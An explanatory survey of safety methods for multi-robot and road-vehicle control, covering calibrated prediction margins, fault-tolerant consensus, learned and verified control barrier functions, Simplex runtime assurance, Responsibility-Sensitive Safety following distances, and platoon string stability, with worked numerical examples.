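*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. With a margin calibrated once for a 90% target, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the predicted region for the whole run. The margin was about 0.54 m, but about 0.78 m was needed. A pedestrian who leaves the region by backing away from the car is not necessarily in danger, but the 90% figure is no longer valid.

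The obvious remedy is to record new data after every change and calibrate again. This failed at first too, because each new margin came from the reactions to the previous driving plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the change of plan:

new margin ≥ latest measured error bound + β × (largest change in the car's commands).

The constant β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift when the car's commands change. The difficulty is that the new commands themselves depend on the new margin. If a change of 1 m in the margin can shift the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres, the smallest valid margin is

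(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where r is the old margin and q the measured error bound, provided that q is no larger than r. With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the new margin is 1.04 m. If q stays the same, the next is 0.85 m. The car starts out very cautious and approaches people more closely only as fast as the data justify.

In the simulation, this kept the pedestrian within the predicted region at the target rate throughout. A second test, with one drone among five others, also met its target. That test used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the margin settles requires κ below one third. The simulations used up to 1,000 runs for each update. The safety proof requires an initial margin that is known to be safe, and it assumes that people's reactions change gradually. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may step out or wait depending on a tiny difference in the car's speed, and then no moderate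 β is valid.

Safety margins can also be too cautious. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that all plan around one another. With two vehicles and a permitted miss rate of 15%, a single calibration led to misses in only 0.3% of predictions. The vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and 90.5% of runs succeeded. With three vehicles, all using such margins, 40.4% of predictions missed against a target of 10%, but only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, so a missed prediction is a poor measure of danger.

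Binny and Dixit repeated the calibration four times and retrained the predictor each time. This reduced the misses with three vehicles to 7.1%, and 97% of runs succeeded. Their guarantee applies only once the margins have stopped changing. When they recalibrated without retraining, the margins seemed to settle after four rounds but later began to change again.

### Robots that send false values

A faulty robot can mislead its neighbours as well as fail to do its share. In the earlier example, two agents share the constraint u₁ + 2u₂ + 5 ≤ 0. Under the fixed split, agent 1 chooses −3 and agent 2 should choose −1. If agent 2 fails and issues 0, the left-hand side is 2 and the constraint is violated. With the auxiliary numbers of Tan and Dimarogonas, agent 2 can do more damage by reporting a y₂ that makes y₁ − y₂ equal to −3, as if it had taken over all of agent 1's work. Agent 1 then also issues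 0, and the left-hand side is 5. Agent 1 could prevent this by never giving up any of its original share, but it would lose the benefit of exchanging messages.

A constraint that relies on both agents following the agreed rule is no longer guaranteed to hold if either is faulty. A robot that suspects its neighbour is faulty has to treat that neighbour as uncontrolled and keep the larger distances this requires.

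A group can better tolerate false reports when several robots independently supply the same information, such as the position of a person in an aisle. If at most F reports are false, a robot that receives 2F + 1 reports along one axis can discard the F highest and the F lowest and use the remaining value. This value always lies within the range of the honest reports. If it were higher than all of them, it and the F discarded values above it would be false, making F + 1 false reports in total. The same argument applies at the lower end. A robot can therefore tolerate one false report out of three, or two out of five. If honest robots report 4.0 m and 4.1 m and a faulty one reports 9 m, the result is 4.1 m.

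Agreeing on a decision, such as which of two aisles to close, takes more robots because a faulty robot can send different messages to different neighbours. With three robots, A may receive "left" from B, while C reports that B told it "right". A cannot tell whether B sent two different messages or C is passing on a false one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in the early 1980s that agreement with F faulty members requires at least 3F + 1 members, so four robots can tolerate one faulty robot. If messages arrive within a known time, digital signatures remove this limit because C can no longer alter what B sent.

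Both counts assume that every robot can communicate with every other. In a larger fleet, robots often average values only with their neighbours, for instance to estimate how well connected the group is. LeBlanc and colleagues showed in 2013 that this averaging still works when each robot discards the F highest and F lowest values from its neighbours, provided that no robot has more than F faulty neighbours and the communication graph has enough links. There are enough links if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. For F = 1, this takes at least five robots, even if all of them are linked. A fleet that meets the condition in an open hall may no longer meet it when the robots spread out along the aisles. These counts also offer little assurance for a fleet whose robots all run the same software, since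 one programming error can make them all faulty at once.

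## Learned barrier functions and the monitors that back them up

The proofs in the previous sections assume that a barrier function is already known. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt could derive theirs from a braking distance because the robots in their model accelerate equally well in every direction. A quadrotor must tilt to accelerate sideways, and its state has 12 numbers, including its angles and their rates of change. The grid method used for the Segway, with 75 values for each number, would need about 3 × 10²² points for a single quadrotor.

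Designers often fall back on a general-purpose formula. They take h = D² − D_s² and require ψ = dh/dt + a₀h to stay non-negative, much as Book and Bradley do. For two robots that approach each other head-on, this caps the closing speed at

a₀(D² − D_s²)/(2D),

which does not depend on how hard the robots can brake. The table compares the cap with the greatest closing speed from which the robots in the earlier example can still stop in time, when each brakes at 2 m/s² and D_s is 1 m.

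| Distance | Can still stop from | Cap with a₀ = 1 | Cap with a₀ = 3 | Cap with a₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.8 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 2.25 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 4.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 13.3 m/s |
| 5 m | 5.7 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 7.2 m/s | 24 m/s |

With a₀ = 1, the robots drive much more slowly than they need to. With a₀ = 10, the barrier classifies some states as safe even though braking can no longer keep the robots apart. Setting a₀ = 3 is too cautious at 2 m and too permissive at 5 m.

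If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for a better barrier. But Zhang, So and colleagues (*GCBF+*, 2024) point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials.

### Training a barrier and a controller together

A neural network can represent a barrier that has no simple formula. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two networks at once in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*. Both take the states of an agent and its neighbours as input, and one outputs the margin h while the other outputs the command.

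Training adjusts the networks to reduce a loss, which adds up how badly they break the barrier conditions on a set of sampled states. Each sample contributes

- max(0, γ − h) if agents may start there,
- max(0, γ + h) if it is dangerous,
- max(0, γ − dh/dt − α(h)) if h is not negative there.

The constant γ is a small margin, 0.01 in the experiments. If the network outputs h = −0.03 at a permitted starting state, that sample adds 0.04 to the loss. When the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold at every sample. The last term depends on the command through dh/dt, so training fits the barrier and the controller to each other at the same time. A further term, with a weight of 0.1, pulls the commands towards those of a nominal controller.

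The number of neighbours changes as agents move, but a neural network normally needs an input of fixed size. Qin and colleagues therefore convert each neighbour's state into a list of numbers of fixed length, then combine the lists by keeping only the largest value at each position. The number and order of the neighbours do not affect the length of the combined list, and their order does not affect its values. This allowed them to train with 8 agents and copy the networks to 1,024 agents.

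Speed was a large part of the appeal. An evaluation run with 32 simulated drones took about 200 seconds, while Qin and colleagues put the same run at more than 70 hours for an earlier method that predicts a backup manoeuvre at every step.

The agents still collided sometimes. Qin and colleagues explain that the conditions can fail at states met in testing even if they hold on every training sample. Their safety measure is lenient because it is the share of time agents spend outside the dangerous set. An agent that hits another and spends 1% of the run in that set still scores 99%. They also enlarged the area as they added agents, so the 1,024 agents were about as far apart as the original 8.

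### One function for a group of any size

GCBF+, published in a journal in 2025, replaces the list of neighbours with a graph. Its nodes are the agents and the points where their lidar beams hit obstacles. Each agent is linked to every node within its sensing range R. A graph neural network weights each link, adds up the weighted contributions and outputs one number, h, for each agent. Zhang and colleagues call a valid function of this kind a graph control barrier function, or GCBF.

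The theorem concerns one function, h, that every agent applies to its own surroundings. It assumes that the CBF condition holds for each agent in every possible arrangement, and that any arrangement with a collision gives at least one agent a negative h value. If so, a group of any size stays free of collisions as long as every agent starts with a non-negative value.

The proof is difficult because an agent's neighbours change. While they stay the same, h remains nonnegative by the usual argument. A neighbour can enter or leave only at distance R, where the definition requires an agent to have no influence on h or its gradient. So h does not jump when the graph changes, and the same argument applies to the new set of neighbours. The proof does not depend on the total number of agents, because only a limited number can fit within R of any one agent without touching.

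The agents do not exchange commands. Each relies on its neighbours to run the same trained controller, so the theorem assumes cooperation, as a fixed split does.

### How GCBF+ learns what is safe

An agent that has not yet collided with anything may already be unable to avoid a collision, such as a car too close to a stationary lorry to stop. Qin and colleagues did not account for such states, and neither did an earlier version of GCBF+. If training requires a positive margin at one of these states, no valid barrier can exist.

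GCBF+ labels its training samples by letting the current controller drive the simulated agents for another 32 steps, or about one second. It labels an agent's present state safe if the agent avoids collisions throughout, and unsafe if the agent is already in collision. It leaves all other states unlabelled. With a look-ahead of only 4 steps, agents collided more often. With 64 steps none collided, but training was slower and 98% of agents reached their goals.

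Zhang and colleagues also changed GCBF+ to solve a QP for the whole group during training, with the current h as the barrier, and to train the controller to stay close to the solution instead of the nominal command. Staying close to the nominal command conflicts with safety wherever that command is unsafe, so the loss cannot reach zero and the designer has to balance the two aims by hand. The QP solution already meets the safety condition, so the aims no longer conflict. The agents do not need the central QP after training. Training took about three hours on a desktop computer, and the controller occupies 1.5 MB on each agent.

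### The distance between the theorem and the trained network

The theorem requires the condition to hold in every arrangement, but training checks it only on samples, which cover crowded arrangements especially poorly. In the simulations, agents had a radius of 0.05 and a sensing range of 0.5, so in two dimensions about 90 others fit within range of one agent without touching it. Training with eight agents can never put more than seven others within range of one agent, and at random positions in the 4-unit-wide training area, an agent would have only 0.3 on average.

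The smoothness condition also holds only approximately. Zhang and colleagues observed that the link weights approach zero as a neighbour nears the edge of the range, although no term in the loss enforces this. But the weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so a new neighbour can still cause a small jump in h.

They acknowledge that it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that the trained controller always keeps the agents safe. The theorem explains why a function trained on a small group could work for a large one, but experiments are needed to test whether a given trained network does.

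### Tests with a thousand agents

In simulations, GCBF+ controlled up to 1,024 agents after training with 8. An agent counted as safe only if it never collided during the run, a much stricter measure than the one in the 2021 work. In the tests with over 1,000 agents, more than 80% were safe. That still allows about 200 of the 1,024 to collide, which is far too many for a real fleet.

How tightly the agents are packed matters more than how many there are. With 1,024 agents in an area 32 units wide, each has on average 0.8 others within range, and over 98% reached their goals safely, even among 128 obstacles. In the hardest two-dimensional tests, the same number of agents shared an area 8 units wide, which puts about 13 others within range of each.

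Zhang and colleagues compared GCBF+ with InforMARL, a multi-agent reinforcement learning method. In reinforcement learning, agents try out actions in simulation and learn those that earn the most reward. Designers usually express safety as a penalty for collisions, which discourages them but does not forbid them. If a shortcut earns 10 points and a collision loses 100, taking the shortcut increases the average reward as long as it leads to a collision less than one time in ten. InforMARL worked well only when the weight on the collision penalty was between 1 and 10. With smaller weights its agents collided too often, and with larger ones too few reached their destinations.

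The share of agents that reached their goals without colliding was up to 44 percentage points higher with GCBF+ than with InforMARL for car-like agents, and up to 45 points higher for a detailed drone model. However, counting those that collided, nearly all of InforMARL's agents reached their goals even in dense crowds, while the share fell for GCBF+. The GCBF+ loss does not reward agents for resolving deadlocks, and the nominal controller cannot resolve them either.

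The hand-written barriers in the main comparison were general-purpose. With a small α, they were about as safe as GCBF+, but many agents did not reach their goals. With a larger α, the required commands exceeded the motors' limits. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used the braking-distance barrier of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, with full braking as the fallback. Almost 100% of those agents stayed safe, but few reached their goals because they braked so often. For agents simple enough to have such a formula, learning therefore mainly helps more of them reach their goals. The case for a learned barrier is stronger for cars and drones, which have no comparable formula.

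The hardware tests used palm-sized Crazyflie drones. Six of them swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 9% per trial, at 95% confidence. Another 8 trials with large obstacles also succeeded. In other flights, the drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random, and landed on moving ground robots. One laptop computed all the commands. The drones had no lidar, so the software simulated lidar readings from their known positions.

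### Successors that need less data or no nominal controller

Two methods from 2025, Discrete GCBF PPO and Def-MARL, combine barrier ideas with reinforcement learning and no longer need a nominal controller. Discrete GCBF PPO learns from a simulator without using the equations of motion. Def-MARL sets an upper limit on each agent's task cost and searches for the lowest limit at which the safety constraints still hold, which keeps safety as a constraint rather than a term in the reward. Neither method comes with a proof that its trained networks satisfy their conditions everywhere.

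*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) builds rotational symmetry into the network so that it has less to learn. If an entire scene is rotated by 90 degrees, the danger stays the same and the right command rotates with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, whereas this one can apply what it learns from a neighbour to the north to a neighbour to the east. In the paper's simulations, it was safer and more successful than earlier learned barriers, including in larger and denser groups.

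If the network and the dynamics share an exact symmetry, the barrier condition is easier to check, because a condition that holds in one arrangement also holds in every rotated copy. It may still fail in an arrangement that is not a copy of any tested one.

### What exact verification can handle

Verifiers such as Marabou can prove that a network satisfies a condition everywhere in a region. Many networks consist of units that are either off or pass on a weighted sum, so the network is linear as long as no unit switches. The verifier searches the combinations of on and off units and either proves that the condition holds for all of them or returns a counterexample, a state where it fails. The number of combinations can double with each added unit.

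In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train a controller and its certificates, then run a verifier to look for counterexamples. They add each counterexample and 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data, and retrain until the verifier finds no more.

Their certificates cover liveness as well as safety. Each agent i has a function V_i that is zero at its goal and positive elsewhere, and the controller must satisfy

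dV_i/dt ≤ Σ λ_ij V_j,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours. The factor for a neighbour cannot be negative, so an agent may move away from its goal for a while to help one that is farther from its own. Suppose two agents have V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 6, with a factor of −1 for their own value and 0.5 for the other's. V₁ may then rise at a rate of 1, while V₂ must fall at a rate of 5 or more. All agents converge if every eigenvalue of the matrix of factors has a negative real part.

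The barrier condition has the same form with the inequality reversed. Inside the safe set, the neighbours' terms can only make this condition stricter, so the benefit of cooperation comes from the convergence condition.

The main example is a platoon. Training and verification took 37 minutes for three following vehicles and two hours for six, but timed out for 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the networks from the three-vehicle platoon for 30 and 300 vehicles, which adds no training or verification time, on the grounds that every vehicle has the same kind of surroundings.

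The theorem behind this reuse does not cover a new system that is larger than the verified one, because it requires a map that assigns each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one. The safety part probably still carries over, because each vehicle's barrier condition involves only the vehicles near it. Convergence is less certain. For example, if every vehicle had a factor of −1.5 for itself and 1 for each vehicle next to it, three vehicles in a line would meet the eigenvalue condition, but four would not.

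The verifier also uses a neural approximation of the vehicles' dynamics and discrete time steps, so Zhou and colleagues require the conditions to hold with a margin that covers the errors from both. They measure the approximation error on a grid of states and treat the largest value found there as the largest anywhere. In simulation, the certified controller had an average time to collision of 27.9 seconds, compared with 24.0 for certificates without cooperation and 27.4 for the original uncertified controller. The gain over the original controller is small, so the method's main contribution is the proof, which covers a handful of vehicles.

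### Estimating how often the condition fails

When engineers cannot obtain an exact proof, they can estimate from samples how often the barrier condition fails. *Distributed Safe Control Design and Probabilistic Safety Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) does this for agents that exchange messages to solve a shared quadratic program. In practice the agents have to stop before the exchange has fully converged, so their commands may violate a barrier condition. The agents draw random states and check the conditions together, without a central computer, then use the results to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation.

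By the simplest bound of this kind, if 3,000 independent random states all satisfy the condition, then fewer than about 0.1% of states violate it, with 95% confidence. For a robot that issues 50 commands a second, one bad state in 1,000 could still mean a failure every 20 seconds. The bound also applies only to states drawn in the same way as the samples. Robots that crowd around a doorway may spend most of their time in states that random sampling rarely produces.

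### Repairing a certificate after something has changed

A verified certificate can become invalid when the environment changes, for example when someone leaves a pallet in a warehouse aisle. Training and verifying everything again takes too long, so *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle.

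The method first changes only the last layer of the certificate network, leaving the controller and the other layers fixed. The certificate's conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find new weights quickly. If no weights satisfy the conditions, the method adjusts the controller as well, and if that fails, it retrains both inside the box. It checks the conditions on a grid, with enough extra margin to guarantee that they also hold between the grid points. A final check covers every way of entering or leaving the box, where the old and new certificates have to fit together.

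Lv and colleagues tested this on four small control problems, each with one controller, and added obstacles one at a time. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | Full retraining, 1st obstacle | Repair, 1st obstacle | Repair, 3rd obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | not finished after 7,200 | 932 | 86 |

Later repairs were faster because they could start from an earlier one. Full retraining failed on every problem once there was a second obstacle. The reported speed-ups average 17.3 times and range from 3.5 to 26 times, based on the three cases where retraining succeeded.

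The size of the box strongly affected the repair. At 0.6 times the default size, the repair failed on both problems for which Lv and colleagues report figures. At 1.4 times, it needed local retraining, which took almost 15 minutes for the pendulum.

Lv and colleagues also compared the repairs with a shield, a monitor that checks every command and replaces unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds of computing, and 97% of runs succeeded. The repairs took 96 seconds in total, and every run succeeded. They consider shielding the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears.

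Nobody has yet shown that such repairs work for groups, where the grid would also have to cover the neighbouring robots' states. A repair that changes one robot's controller may also invalidate its neighbours' certificates, if those certificates rely on the robot's old behaviour.

### A trusted backup on every agent

Even a 14-second repair is too slow for a robot already approaching the obstacle. The robot needs another safeguard until the repair is finished, as does any robot with an unverified network. One such safeguard is runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup before the untrusted controller can cause harm.

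The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for single systems. It has an advanced controller that may be unsafe, a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Simplex leaves the advanced controller's commands unchanged until it switches to the baseline controller, whereas a safety filter makes slight corrections to commands.

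*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent its own copy of all three parts. A longer version with the same title (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) adds a way to avoid states where the backup has no permitted command.

Each decision module checks one time step ahead, assuming that its own agent carries out the advanced controller's command and every neighbour takes the worst possible action. If any barrier value could become negative, the baseline controller takes over. The collision barrier is the speed margin of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt.

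In the earlier head-on example, with the robots 3 m apart and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the margin is 1 m/s. If both accelerate towards each other at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the margin falls to about 0.3 m/s, so the advanced controller may continue. At a closing speed of 3.5 m/s, the margin would fall from 0.5 to −0.25 m/s, so the baseline controller would take over. But if the advanced controller is already braking fully at that speed, the margin falls only to 0.15 m/s and no switch is needed. The advanced controller resumes control once the margins would stay positive for several steps, even under the agents' worst-case actions. This longer look-ahead keeps the agent from switching back and forth.

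The baseline controller is designed only for safety. It picks the command that raises the barrier values fastest, with most weight on the smallest values, while satisfying the agent's half of every shared constraint.

### Why local safety is enough

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the whole group stays safe if every agent follows this scheme. They need only show that any two neighbours remain safe for one more step, which they do by checking three cases.

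If at least one agent in a pair runs its advanced controller, that agent has already checked that the pair stays safe whatever the other does, including any command from the other's baseline controller. If both run their baseline controllers, each satisfies its half of the constraint, and the two halves sum to the full constraint. The group starts in a safe state, so by induction it stays safe.

The theorem places no conditions on the advanced controller, which can be an unverified neural network. It requires that all agents update at the same instant, that each baseline controller has a permitted command whenever it is in control, and that the look-ahead is accurate. However, Mehmood and colleagues estimate the future margin from its current rate of change. In the example at 3 m/s, the estimate is 0.30 and the exact value is 0.27. They leave a bound on this error to future work. The baseline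 controllers' constraints also come from continuous-time theory, although each agent holds its command for a whole step.

### Flocks, rovers and a power grid

The main test was a simulated flock whose advanced controller followed rules for staying close to the others, matching their velocity and avoiding crowding. These rules do not guarantee a minimum distance. The agents had a top speed of 2.5 and a maximum acceleration of 5, had to stay 2 units apart, and made a decision every 0.1 seconds. Two agents at top speed can close 0.5 units in one step and then need 1.25 to stop, so to stay 2 units apart they have to detect each other from at least 3.75 units away, which is within the simulated sensors' range of 4.

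With 15 agents following only the flocking rules, some came within 2 units of each other during the first 42 seconds. With the backup, none came that close in 100 runs, and agents spent only 3.4% of the time under baseline control. Agents that always ran the baseline controller also stayed at least 2 units apart, but the flock broke up because nothing held it together.

With 30 agents, some baseline controllers had no permitted command because their neighbours had left them no room. Mehmood and colleagues therefore added a second condition for switching. At every step, a small linear program measures how much room the constraints leave, and the baseline controller takes over when that room falls below a threshold.

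| Threshold | Runs with a collision | Time under baseline control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 30 | 0% | 9.4% |

In these runs, an agent without a permitted command kept its velocity. Braking might have prevented some of the collisions. The threshold of 30 worked in 100 runs, but there is no proof that it always leaves a permitted command.

The other two studies were smaller. In one, eight simulated rovers drove on collision courses through four rows of waypoints and stayed apart. In the other, a two-second simulation of a small power grid, the backup kept voltages within their limits, whereas voltages exceeded them when the advanced controller ran alone. All three studies used simple hand-written rules as the advanced controller, so none tested the backup with a neural network.

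A provably safe baseline controller may be hard to find. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks during operation. The agent carries out a command from the advanced controller only if it has also found a safe backup manoeuvre to follow that command. Otherwise, it continues with the last manoeuvre that passed the check. Predictive safety filters use the same idea when they fall back on the rest of an old plan. One of the paper's case studies used model predictive control to coordinate a group of robots, and another used neural networks to fly groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks kept the aircraft from colliding.

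## Safe distances, platoons and messages between road vehicles

Road vehicles usually coordinate through shared expectations, which work with any vehicle. For example, a driver leaves enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard, and trusts a car on a side road to wait. Vehicles with compatible radios can also send each other messages about what they are doing.

### A following distance with a proof

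In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, turn these expectations into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, cannot stop the cars beside it from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

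They also argue that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the car's software would require driving those miles again.

The simplest rule covers one car following another in the same lane. The smallest safe gap between them is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

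or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car is sure to brake at b_min or more, and it assumes that the front car will brake at no more than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

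Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and has by then reached 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 m to stop. If the rear car can only be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m to stop, so the gap must be at least 40.4 m. If it can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², it needs another 27.6 m and the gap can be as small as 12.8 m.

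When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to a for ρ seconds. After that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A rear car that follows this rule never hits the front car, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. This follows by induction, because each period of reaction and braking starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or at a standstill, so the next one also starts safely.

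Under this rule, only the rear car has to satisfy the coupling constraint. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake, and the car on the wrong side has to brake harder. They need 33.2 m between them if each is travelling at 10 m/s, ρ and a are the same, and the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s².

A car can check the RSS rule for following distance separately for each neighbour. Each check sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. The rule never makes a car speed up for someone behind it, so these limits cannot conflict the way those from the person and the rack did for the warehouse robot. Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility.

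*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the rule for driving along a lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the RSS condition as the switching rule in a Simplex architecture and the prescribed response as the baseline controller.

### The parameters carry the burden

The main objection to RSS is that its guarantee is only as reliable as the values put into it. If the front car in the second example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 17.8 m, 5 m more than it has. The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car can brake. Allowing for an instant stop would require a gap of 37.8 m, and traffic would hardly flow if every car did this.

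Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how widely the required gap can vary. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the work and employed one of the three. The table gives the required gap at 25 m/s when the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 0.3 g during that time.

| Braking the rear car is sure of | Required gap |
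|---|---|
| 1 g | 16.7 m |
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m |
| 0.05 g, as on ice | 695 m |

Across all the conditions considered, the gap ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m. The largest gap is for a car on ice following one whose braking has no assumed limit. Always keeping that gap would be impractical on a dry road.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the formula gives too small a gap. The original proof assumes that the front car's maximum braking is stronger than the braking guaranteed for the rear car. If instead the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², both from 20 m/s and with the other values as before, the formula gives a gap of zero because the rear car needs less room to stop. But the rear car responds half a second late and gains 1.9 m on the front car before their speeds match, so the cars would collide while braking if the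 initial gap were smaller than that. The corrected formula also accounts for the distance between the cars when their speeds are equal.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on parameters and argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, such as a flat, dry motorway at about 55 mph. Engineers can prove the car safe for the worst case within each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. For instance, when the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would switch to a set that allows for ice even if it had not yet detected any.

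This keeps the proofs exact, but the uncertainty is now in which set to choose. It allows much shorter gaps on good roads, but a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will rely on a proof that doesn't hold for the road it is on. Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose the set. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings.

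### What a car may assume about others

Other safety models need similar assumptions, so the engineering association IEEE has published a standard, IEEE 2846, which its working group completed in 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. For example, a model of one car following another must include an assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake. The assumptions cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which excludes some behaviour that is physically possible.

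The standard does not require developers to use RSS. It lists attributes that safety models have in common and ways to check whether a model includes the required assumptions. A recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, helps developers choose values for these assumptions in a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate them. Two developers could therefore assume maximum braking of 8 and 10 m/s², and in the earlier example their cars would leave gaps of 12.8 and 17.8 m. The standard makes this difference visible but does not establish which car is safe enough.

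IEEE 2846 excludes errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe. A developer needs separate evidence that the car detects the vehicle ahead and measures its speed correctly.

### Why disturbances grow along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses sensors such as radar to follow the car ahead. It usually keeps a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed. A 1-second gap, for example, is 20 m at 20 m/s. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages, so a car can detect that the one ahead is braking before the distance between them has noticeably changed. A line of vehicles following each other closely in this way is called a platoon.

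A controller that works well for one follower can fail in a long line. Suppose each car adjusts its speed v according to

dv/dt = (s/T − v)/τ,

where s is the distance to the car ahead, T the desired time gap and τ the time the car takes to adjust. Any single follower settles down if the car ahead holds its speed. But if that car speeds up and slows down repeatedly, the follower may do so more strongly, and the next car more strongly still. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass down it. For this controller, string stability requires T ≥ 2τ, as Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) explain in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*.

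With T = τ = 1 second, a speed oscillation with a period of about 9 seconds grows by 15% from each car to the next. If the leader's speed varies by 1 m/s either way, the eighth follower's varies by 3.2 m/s. With T = 2 seconds, no oscillation grows. In *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017), Besselink and Johansson use a stricter definition of string stability, which must hold for lines of any length and for disturbances acting on any car.

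Commercial ACC systems have generally not been string stable. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 study of seven different ACC vehicles, none of which was string stable at any setting. In a line of eight vehicles, a speed disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph, and the last vehicle slowed so much that its ACC switched off. In another experiment, seven ACC vehicles drove almost 500 km together on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to slow responses, which manufacturers accept to keep the ride comfortable.

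Radio messages help because the follower can respond sooner. In tests, a line of the same four cars was string unstable with ACC and string stable with CACC. An earlier field test used a time gap of 0.6 seconds instead of the usual 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. The time gap still has a lower limit, which depends on the controller and on delays in the messages and the car. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in simulations of electric cars, disturbances grew with a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not with gaps above 0.4 seconds.

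### Braking in a platoon, with and without messages

A string-stable platoon can still crash, as *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) points out. String stability concerns how disturbances spread, not whether a car has enough room for an emergency stop.

Suppose radio shortens the response time in an emergency from 0.5 seconds, as in the earlier example, to 0.1 seconds. Under the RSS formula, the required gap then falls from 12.8 to 2.5 m if both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If the follower can only be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², the gap falls from 40.4 to 28.0 m. Faster messages do not make up for weaker braking, so platoons of mixed vehicles need larger gaps or a reliable estimate of each vehicle's braking.

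The gap must also be long enough to be safe when messages stop. At 20 m/s, a time gap of 0.6 seconds is 12 m. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, 12 m is enough if the follower is sure to brake at 5.8 m/s². Without messages, the response time might return to 0.5 seconds, which would make 12 m too short even if the follower brakes at 8 m/s².

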